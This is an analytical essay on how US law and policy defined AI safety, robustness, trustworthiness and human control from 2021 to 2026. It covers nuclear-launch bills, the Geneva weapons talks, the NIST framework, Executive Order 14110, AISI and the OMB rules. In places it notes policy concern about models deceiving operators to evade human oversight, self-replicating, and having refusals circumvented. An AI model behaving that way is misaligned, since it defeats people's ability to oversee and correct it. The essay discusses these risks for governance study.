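The campaigners' phrase reached Congress in a bill about nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the Defense Department from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapon "not subject to meaningful human control". Unlike the directive, the bill defined its standard, which required people to control the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use.

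The bill would have written into law something close to existing policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That policy was broader than the bill in one respect, because it covered the information that reaches the president. An AI warning system that wrongly reported incoming missiles would not launch anything or select a target, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill never passed and expired with that Congress in January 2025.

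Congress used weaker language in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it names include the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. The section only states a policy, and it does not ban spending or define a positive human action. Turning a launch key would presumably count, even if the officer turned it on a computer's advice with seconds to think, so the American argument about reflexive button-pressing applies here too.

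American diplomats were willing to use the word "control" for nuclear decisions. In February 2023 the State Department published a declaration on military AI that called for "human control and involvement" in those decisions, though it dropped the passage from the version that other countries joined in November. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word is easier to accept for a decision that one person makes, and may never have to make, than for thousands of drone strikes.

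### Judgment beforehand or control at each strike

Governments that think human judgment beforehand can be enough cite the speed of incoming threats. Singapore's delegate described an air defense system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for an operator to usefully intervene, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Commanders can still decide where to place the system, what it may fire at and when to turn it on. Germany said in 2025 that people will exercise control mostly before a weapon selects its targets. France said that people should exercise control when they program the system and set the mission's limits, but that some situations need more direct control.

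Human Rights Watch replied that control must come at the time of attack. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change quickly. Suppose a commander sees an empty road at noon and launches a drone to destroy any armored vehicle on it until 12:30. At 12:25 a bus full of civilians stops beside an armored vehicle. The drone can still strike, based on a judgment that was sound at noon but that nobody has updated since.

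The dispute is therefore largely about how much can change between a person's last decision and the explosion. Very little can change when a ship fires a missile interceptor, and requiring a person to approve each shot would probably get people killed. Much more can change while a drone searches for targets over a town for hours, and there Human Rights Watch has the better case. The group also doubts that such weapons would stay in unpopulated areas, since weapons tend to spread and people misuse them.

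The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a position between the two. Its delegate told the 2026 session that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but that they must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Limits on area, duration and types of target are ways to do this. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. But the directive sets no maximum, so the drone on the road complies if the commander intended half an hour.

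### The Geneva texts of 2025 and 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which makes decisions by consensus. By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the convention's expert group, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To meet this requirement, states should, among other things, limit the duration, area and number of engagements, keep the system from significantly changing its own mission without a person's intervention, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

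In the group's last week, at the start of September 2026, the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the new order "human" describes only judgment, whereas before it could also describe control. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could easily be read as meaning ongoing human control of the weapon. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces use. Canada and Panama preferred the old order but accepted the new one. On the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

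The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version omits references to ethics, predictability and explainability. It also omits design and development, which is odd because the Pentagon's own rule is about how engineers design weapons.

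On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

Any accord would bind the United States only if it joined, so for now American practice depends mainly on the Pentagon's own rules. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command to bring military drone operations together. Congress has mostly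 asked to be kept informed. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Defense Department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Neither provision lets the committees block a change.

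## How NIST defined trustworthy, safe and robust AI, 2021 to early 2023

NIST had to define the vocabulary for civilian AI, while the Pentagon kept its own for weapons. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework with common definitions for twelve terms, including explainability and interpretability.

NIST began with a public request for information, published on July 29, 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). It admitted that defining trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways" was still a work in progress. NIST also changed Congress's list of terms. It restored accuracy and reliability, which had been in its 2019 standards plan but which Congress had left out, and it dropped ethics, validation and verification. It classed transparency, fairness and accountability as "principles", separate from "characteristics" such as safety and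 robustness.

### Drafts and comments

NIST invited comments from companies, civil society groups, universities, standards bodies and governments, including tribal and foreign ones. It first gave them three weeks, then extended the deadline to September 15 (NIST, 2021). *PAI Submits Response to NIST's Request for Information* describes how Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and advocacy groups together, offered its database of AI incidents as a model. A Stanford submission, *Response to "Request for Information"*, pointed out that NIST's earlier frameworks had each covered one kind of digital risk, such as cybersecurity. It argued that because AI runs inside ordinary software, Congress had in effect asked for a framework for digital risks in general.

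A concept paper followed in December 2021. The first full draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), came out in March and sorted the words into three classes. Robustness was a technical characteristic, which developers control and can measure with standard tests. Safety, privacy and bias were "socio-technical" characteristics, which people have to judge in context. Fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles. The second draft, issued in August 2022, replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics.

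NIST published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023, after three workshops and many smaller meetings. Several key words changed meaning while it was being developed.

| | March 2022 draft | August 2022 draft | January 2023 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Algorithmic processes that learn from data | Systems that produce outputs for "human-defined objectives" | Same, without "human-defined" |
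| Robust | Not very sensitive to factors outside anyone's control | Able to keep up performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Same |
| Safe | Free, or nearly free, of failures and conditions that make a system dangerous | Causes no "physical or psychological harm" and does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Same, without "physical or psychological harm" |
| Trade-offs among characteristics | Part of managing risk | "always involved" | "usually involved" |

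By dropping "human-defined", months before the OECD did, NIST covered systems that pursue goals nobody gave them more clearly than the 2020 act does.

Chris McClean of Avanade, a consulting firm, annotated both drafts, and his notes help explain some of the other changes. He complained that the March draft covered physical safety but not mental health. In August NIST added psychological harm, inside a quotation credited to an international standard. The final version quotes the same standard without those words. Older engineering standards don't have them either, so NIST may have been correcting a misquotation. A lawyer could still argue that "health" includes mental health, for example if a chatbot made a user's depression worse, but the text no longer makes this explicit.

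McClean also objected that "accountable" describes people and organizations, not systems, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan. NIST kept both terms, but acknowledged in its final text that accountability and transparency also depend on a system's external setting, which partly answers the first objection.

### The seven characteristics

Under the final framework, trustworthy AI is:

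- valid and reliable, meaning that it meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps working without failure
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats the first characteristic on its list, "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition for the rest. It places robustness under that characteristic, together with accuracy, rather than listing it separately. The second half of the framework sets out tasks in four groups, called govern, map, measure and manage. Through these tasks, an organization assigns responsibility for its AI, works out what could go wrong, tests for it and acts on the results.

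NIST warned that working on the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because improving one can weaken another. Suppose a hospital has only a few hundred records of a rare disease and adds random noise to protect patients' privacy. A model trained on the noisy records will make more mistakes, and these may fall mostly on the smallest groups of patients, so protecting privacy can reduce both accuracy and fairness. NIST wrote that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. The resolution depends on the values at stake, and organizations should reach it openly and be able to justify it.

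The final text also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", replacing a sentence in the August draft that called it greater than the sum of its parts. Scoring a system by the lowest of its seven characteristics, as the new wording seems to suggest, would require comparing, say, its explainability with its security on one scale, and NIST offers no such scale. NIST also wrote that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, so an organization can decide that a system's weakest one doesn't matter.

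### Where "safe" and "robust" came from

NIST took both definitions from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. It came out in July, a month before NIST's second draft. It covers information technology in general, and most of its definitions are copied from earlier standards.

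Under NIST's definition of "safe", an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), part of a reference guide for systems engineers, traces nearly the same wording to a 1998 standard on software integrity, which predates almost all of the machine learning the definition now covers.

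Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the ISO/IEC committee on AI, lists other definitions from ISO and IEC side by side. One defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which is close to the usual engineering sense. Anyone using that definition has to say how much risk is tolerable, whereas the definition NIST chose requires someone to say which conditions count. The maker of a delivery robot could define them as dry sidewalks in daylight, and then the robot's behavior on ice would not affect whether it counted as safe. The maker would still need to decide how likely an injury must be before a pedestrian is "endangered", although the definition doesn't mention probability.

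NIST defined robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The 2022 ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology has almost the same definition but ends it with "under any circumstances". No system could literally meet the ISO/IEC definition, since every camera fails in total darkness. But that definition would clearly include deliberate tampering, while a system can meet NIST's without facing an attacker.

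ISO and IEC list controllability, the property that lets a person or other outside agent intervene in a system's functioning, among the characteristics of trustworthiness. NIST did not include it in its own seven characteristics, even though Congress had allowed NIST to work on control. NIST does mention the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system as a practical approach to safety, and one task in the second half of its framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance doesn't fit its intended use. But an agency that checked a system against only the seven characteristics would find human control covered under safety, without its own definition.

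The framework also omits the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". In 2021 NIST had written that the framework should define both trust and trustworthiness. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness calls it "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and lists its characteristics. A system could easily meet the ISO/IEC definition if stakeholders' expectations were low, but that definition does require evidence.

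### One classifier, two answers

A made-up example shows how much depends on which sense of "robust" a tester uses. A company tests software that recognizes road signs on 1,000 photographs, under three conditions:

| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 950 | 95% |
| The same signs in fog, rain or snow | 900 | 90% |
| Clear photographs that a tester has altered to cause errors | 50 | 5% |

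In the standards sense, robustness is how well the software maintains its performance when conditions change. Its accuracy falls from 95 percent in clear weather to 90 percent in bad weather, a loss of 5 percentage points. If the company had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 10 points, it could call the software robust.

In the adversarial sense, the software must give the right answer for every small change an attacker could make to a photograph. The tester searched for a harmful change to each of the 1,000 photographs. The software had already misread 50 of them without tampering, and the tester found a harmful change for 900 of the other 950. At most 5 percent of the photographs meet the adversarial condition, because a better search might also find harmful changes for some of the remaining 50.

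Averaging the results would not help. Suppose that on real roads 70 percent of signs appear in clear conditions, 29.9 percent in bad weather and 0.1 percent after tampering. The software's overall accuracy would be

0.70 × 95 + 0.299 × 90 + 0.001 × 5 ≈ 93.4 percent,

compared with 93.5 percent if nobody tampered with any signs. The average is a fair guide to ordinary driving because nobody chooses the weather to cause a crash. An attacker does choose, and would pick the stop sign at a busy crossing.

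NIST lists adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered in this way, as a common concern under "secure and resilient", so a company that worked through all seven characteristics should find the problem. But NIST's definition of "secure" is mostly about preventing unauthorized access and use, and putting stickers on a stop sign does not give anyone access to the system. "Resilient", which NIST defines as withstanding unexpected adverse events, fits better. NIST also wrote that a robust system should limit harm to people in unexpected settings, and a strict tester might count tampering as an unexpected setting.

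The word "robust" can mislead when it is used alone, as in a contract or brochure. A buyer who relied on NIST's definition could accept the sign software without learning about the 5 percent. The Pentagon's revised weapons directive, issued the same month as the framework, calls for AI that is robust in both senses, so the same software would not meet that standard.

### "Safe" in the Blueprint and the CHIPS and Science Act

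Two other federal texts of 2022 used "safe" differently. In October the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It described five protections that the public should have when organizations use automated systems, and the first was "safe and effective systems". Under this heading, the Blueprint said that nobody should design a system with a foreseeable possibility of endangering a person's safety "or the safety of your community". It also called on developers to consult the communities a system would affect and to be willing not to deploy it.

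One of the Blueprint's examples is software that kept sending police to neighborhoods they already visited often, even though others had more crime. The White House treated this as a problem of safety and effectiveness. Under NIST's framework the same software would probably raise questions about validity and fairness instead, because it is hard to show that an extra patrol endangers anyone's life, health or property. An agency that promised "safe AI" in the Blueprint's sense would have to study how the extra patrols affected residents, while an agency using NIST's definition could limit its study to injuries and damage.

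In a set of answers about the framework, NIST wrote that the framework and the Blueprint "are not contradictory". It said the Blueprint deals with one category of risk, harm to people's rights, opportunities and access to critical services, while the framework covers AI risks in general. That is a fair description of their scope, but the two documents still differ on what "safe" means, and readers could take the word from either one.

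The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, told NIST to expand its staff and research facilities for AI, support standards that promote safe and trustworthy AI, and create a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST had already been drafting for a year. It also allowed NIST to set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or how attackers can break them. The act funded its better-known subsidies to semiconductor factories but only authorized the AI provisions. Congress put "safe" next to "trustworthy", as though it were a separate aim, while NIST treated it as one part of trustworthiness.

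### Whether a system can fail

NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark for any of the seven characteristics, so an AI system cannot fail it. In the March draft, NIST wrote that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system. A company could follow every step, release a system that most people would consider unsafe, and still truthfully advertise that it had used the federal framework for trustworthy AI.

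NIST made the threshold depend on context. It wrote that the acceptable level of risk is "highly contextual and application and use-case specific", and that law, industry norms or the organization itself should set it. If no established guidelines exist, the organization should define a reasonable tolerance and then use the framework to manage risk within it. In that case, a system can fail only against a limit that its owner chose. One company might let the road-sign software lose 10 points of accuracy in bad weather and another only 3. A loss between those limits would pass at the first company and fail at the second, though both would be using the framework correctly.

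NIST is right that one number would not work everywhere. A 5-point loss hardly matters in an app that sorts vacation photographs, but in a car it could kill people. NIST could still have published different thresholds for different uses, or a method for choosing them. McClean asked for something like such a method. One passage implied that organizations without a risk tolerance might not be ready for the framework, and McClean suggested replacing it with simple guidance on how to set one. The final version kept the passage. Voluntary guidance can also include numbers. NIST's encryption guidance gives minimum key lengths, although companies are generally free to ignore it.

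A better defense is that nobody yet knew how to measure most of the characteristics. NIST wrote that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and that people can game or oversimplify existing measures. Cryptographers could defend a minimum key length because they could estimate how long an attacker would need to break the encryption. In 2023 nobody had a comparable estimate for explainability, and adversarial tests gave only an upper limit on robustness. Setting a number too early might have been worse than setting none, and NIST had warned about premature standards in 2019.

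The framework comes closest to a general limit in its guidance on unacceptable risk. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risks sufficiently. But the organization itself decides whether its risk is unacceptable, and nobody checks that decision. A regulator could set a numerical limit in a binding rule, but the framework doesn't require this.

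### The framework in 2026

Version 1.0 was still the current text in mid-2026. NIST had expected to complete a formal review, with outside comments, no later than 2028. But in July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The web copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now opens with a notice of this instruction and of a revision in progress. In March slides on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan.

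The instruction doesn't mention the definitions of safe, secure or robust. It would probably most affect the advice that demographically diverse teams should manage AI risk and the section on fairness, which connects fairness with "equality and equity".

NIST has meanwhile kept using the older term "trustworthy". In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an unsigned online guide. A profile applies the framework to one sector or type of use, so NIST could also use it to set the thresholds that the general text left to context.

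## How "safety" took the lead in the executive branch, 2023 and 2024

NIST's January 2023 framework listed safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. By November 2023 the President had signed an order whose first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure", and NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022, had drawn officials' attention to general models that write text and computer code for anyone who asks.

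### Safety, security and trust in the companies' commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups them under three principles:

- **Safety:** testing models before release, and sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
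- **Security:** protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model, and rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses
- **Trust:** marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting models' limits, studying bias and privacy, and applying AI to problems such as cancer

Here trust was a category alongside safety and security, and it covered most of what they left out. The categories overlapped, because companies promised research on bias under trust and also promised, under safety, to look for bias in red-teaming, which means having testers attack a system to find its faults. The red-teaming was also meant to cover weapons development, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment and models' ability to copy themselves.

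The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe, but does not define "safe". Companies commit to testing their models, but not to holding back a model that does badly on the tests. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without running the promised tests.

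The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments were not enough and that the White House had given no way to hold companies to them. Officials partly agreed, writing that the commitments were only a first step toward binding obligations. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same ground. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

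### The dual-use foundation model

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It defines 33 terms, but "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" are not among them. Its most important new term is "dual-use foundation model", which means an AI model that:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts)
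- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could do so after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

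The third example has no subject. Alignment researchers would probably read it as a model that deceives its own operators. It could also describe a trader who uses a model to hide illegal deals from regulators, since the first two examples are both about people misusing a model. Nobody had to choose between these readings, because the clause only helps define which models count. The clause still put the alignment researchers' worry into a presidential order, whereas the 2016 and 2019 research plans had covered that worry in a paragraph about future research. The clause fits poorly with the order's definition of AI, taken from the 2020 act, under which people define a system's objectives.

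A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted if its developer had trained it to refuse, because users can sometimes get around a refusal and anyone who obtains the weights may be able to undo that training.

### The reporting threshold

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, such models. Nobody can know what a model can do until after training, when it is too late to report the plan, so the order used a measure companies know in advance, the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times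 lower.

Companies and others also had to report large computing clusters, meaning those with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster exactly that large would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days at full speed. Real training uses only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At one third of it, the run would take about five weeks.

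Computing power is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold in 2025 might be more capable than one above it in 2023. The lower threshold for biological models suggests that small specialized models can also be dangerous. But a rule based on measured ability would have needed reliable tests, and NIST was only beginning to write guidance on them. The threshold was reasonable as a temporary trigger for reporting, and the order did not use it to test whether a model was safe.

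Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, the reports had to cover tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list omitted deception, although the definition of the models concerned mentioned it. Neither the reporting requirements nor the interim list set a standard for acceptable results, so a company could report that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon and then release it without breaking section 4.2.

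The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defense. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

### Patients, workers and discrimination

Other parts of the order used "safety" in older senses. One was workplace safety, applied to software that sets the pace of work or watches employees. One of the order's principles is that employers should not use AI in ways that bring new health and safety risks to the workplace. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers on subjects including health, safety, pay and equity, and agencies then had to consider encouraging employers to adopt them.

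The White House ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an "AI safety program" with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect reports of medical errors. The program was to track clinical errors caused by AI, including those that harm patients "through bias or discrimination". A diagnostic tool that misses skin cancer more often in dark-skinned patients would therefore be a safety problem under this program, while under NIST's framework it would raise questions of both safety and fairness.

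The order mostly dealt with discrimination in a separate section, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", which covered subjects such as housing, hiring and criminal justice. It usually named discrimination alongside safety rather than as a kind of safety. An important exception is its definition of AI red-teaming, a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with its developers' cooperation. The flaws listed include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse, so the same kind of test would look for both insulting outputs and instructions for making weapons.

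Drafters moved subjects freely between words. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated material, came under trust in July, but the October order put them in its section on safety and security, together with work on preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material.

### The AI Safety Institute

The order gave the testing work to Commerce, acting through NIST, and did not mention a safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced one in London on November 1, 2023, the day Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), NIST created the institute to support the mandates the order gave Commerce. Neither Congress nor the order had chosen the name, and Commerce changed it in June 2025.

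The institute, known as AISI, published its strategy in May 2024. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support the organizations that coordinate them. The Commerce Department described two principles behind the strategy, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The strategy also linked safety with growth: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." The last two clauses make almost the same argument that the Trump administration had made for "trustworthy" AI in 2019, but the strategy added safety as the cause of trust, which made safety easier to defend to companies.

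NIST also formed a consortium around the institute, which had more than 200 members when it launched in February 2024. NIST said the consortium would support "trustworthy and safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The repetition of "trustworthy" suggests how automatic the phrase had become. Members came from companies, universities and civil society groups, so the consortium could discuss fairness and labeling as well as weapons. When the software company Adobe joined, it said that AI tools must earn trust to be commercially viable.

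AISI's own testing was narrower. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. Brookings (2024), a collection of views on the order, described the work as red-teaming, especially of general-purpose models that might affect national security. The agreements were voluntary, and AISI could not demand a model or block a release. It also had a small budget for the work.

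The order's other main task for NIST was to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework within 270 days. NIST published it on July 26, 2024, the last day allowed. The companion lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, harmful bias, privacy violations, environmental damage and threats to intellectual property. It suggests hundreds of voluntary actions to address them. At AISI, also part of NIST, "safety" mainly meant dangerous capabilities, while the companion covered a much wider range of risks.

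### Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI

OMB gave "safety" its most detailed legal definition of the period in memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on March 28, 2024. It covered AI that federal agencies use themselves. An agency's AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of any of four things:

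- human life or well-being, including mental health, harassment and abuse
- the climate or environment
- critical infrastructure, including voting systems
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information

A year after NIST dropped psychological harm from its definition of "safe," OMB expressly included mental health in its definition of "safety-impacting" AI. The definition also went well beyond injury, covering software that maintains voting machines even if a failure would only produce a wrong count.

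AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities, or access to important government services. OMB listed uses that officials should presume were in each class. The safety list included controlling dams and moving vehicles, and the rights list included screening job applicants and predicting who will commit crimes. Medical diagnosis was on both lists.

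The label changed what an agency had to do. Suppose a government hospital uses one AI system to move a robot arm in its pharmacy and another to screen job applicants. For both, the hospital's department must write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, train the staff who use it, and keep monitoring it. For the hiring software, it must also check whether performance differs significantly between demographic groups, consult the people affected, notify applicants whom the software harms, and offer human review where practicable. OMB thus required agencies to address discrimination but mostly did not classify it as a "safety" issue.

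Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to follow these practices or stop using the AI. They also had to stop if risks stayed above "an acceptable level" after attempts to reduce them. The agency itself chose that level, as in the Pentagon's weapons directive. OMB used the 2018 definition of AI and fixed its main weakness by excluding systems that only follow rules written by people.

The memorandum gave agencies several ways to avoid or delay its required practices. An agency's Chief AI Officer, a post the order created, could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer could also decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. Either decision required a written risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. OMB could also extend the deadline by up to a year.

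The memorandum exempted national security systems. In its reply to comments on the draft, OMB (2024) reported concerns that agencies might use this exemption to shield law enforcement and immigration software with only a slight security purpose. The American Civil Liberties Union criticized exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information and said the memorandum did not address state agencies, even those that receive federal money.

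The rules also depended on agencies reporting honestly which AI systems they used. One contributor to the Brookings collection noted that the Justice Department had listed only four uses of AI in 2023 under the older reporting requirement. None was facial recognition, although congressional auditors had found that the department used it extensively. An agency that left a system off its list would probably not apply the new practices to it either.

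### The national security memorandum

Biden signed a separate memorandum for military and intelligence uses on October 24, 2024. Its title puts American leadership and the use of AI for national security before "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of AI". The memorandum finally defined AI safety, roughly as the means by which people and organizations reduce harm from the malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behavior of AI. This definition does not name discrimination, though an unfair decision could count as a misapplication. The memorandum defined AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage.

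The memorandum also made AISI the government's main contact for voluntary testing of private companies' models and directed it to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. This gave AISI, which was part of a standards agency, a national security role, but it still had no power to compel anyone.

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, limited agencies' own use of AI. According to a contributor to Brookings, it barred them from using AI to track people for exercising protected rights, to suppress free speech or the right to counsel, or to discriminate solely on the basis of a protected category. It also repeated the Pentagon's 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and it required risk assessments and other safeguards for high-impact uses. Another contributor called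 the memorandum a missed opportunity because it mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only indirectly.

### Who had to obey

| Text or body | Main subject of "safety" | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 commitments | Testing powerful new models before release | No one, legally |
| Order 14110, section 4.2 | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | Companies, which had to report |
| Rest of Order 14110 | Patients, workers and consumers, among others | Executive agencies, except independent regulators |
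| AISI | Dangerous capabilities | No one without an agreement |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Twelve risks of generative AI | No one |
| M-24-10 | Harm from agencies' own AI | Agencies, including independent regulators |
| National security memorandum and framework | Misuse, accidents and military or intelligence uses | National security agencies |

Only section 4.2 placed a direct duty on AI companies, which was to provide information. M-24-10 required more, but only from agencies. It could affect companies that sold to them, because an agency needed test results and documentation before it could use a product in either class. None of these texts gave an injured person a new right to sue. The order expressly disclaimed any such right, and OMB wrote that its memorandum created no rights or obligations for the public.

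### The dispute over what safety should cover

Republican critics argued that safety had become a cover for rules about speech and equity. Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 said the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" and called for AI rooted in free speech.

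The charge is weak for the part of the order that bound companies. None of the four subjects on the interim reporting list concerned speech or equity. But later reports were to follow NIST's red-teaming guidance, and the order's definition of red-teaming included a search for discriminatory outputs. NIST could eventually have used that definition to make companies report tests for bias.

The rules for agencies gave critics more evidence. The order directed OMB to recommend safeguards against "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs, terms that leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. OMB required agencies to reduce disparities that "decrease equity". But these rules covered AI that the government runs and buys, and OMB openly classified the equity requirement as a rights protection. In the same memorandum, OMB presumed that any agency AI used to block or limit protected speech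 was rights-impacting and so needed the strictest safeguards.

Some researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies issues such as bias, surveillance and working conditions, had the opposite complaint. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. They argued that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted from harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. On this view, a safety policy focused on self-replicating models would guard against something that might never happen while landlords and employers kept using unfair software.

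The order partly supports this complaint. The only duty it placed on AI developers concerned severe risks from future models, while tenants and job applicants mostly got guidance on existing law. But M-24-10 dealt with present harm and could require an agency to switch off a system. The order's list also doesn't divide neatly into speculative and real harms, because criminals were attacking software long before AI could help them. Self-replication is a better example of a speculative harm.

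The order's defenders replied that the meanings belong together. In the speech that announced AISI, Harris said that officials should address the full range of AI risks. When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? The practical argument for this view is that many of the same methods, such as testing before use, independent review and monitoring afterward, work for both kinds of harm. Medicine is the strongest example, since a diagnostic tool that fails one group of patients both injures them and discriminates against them.

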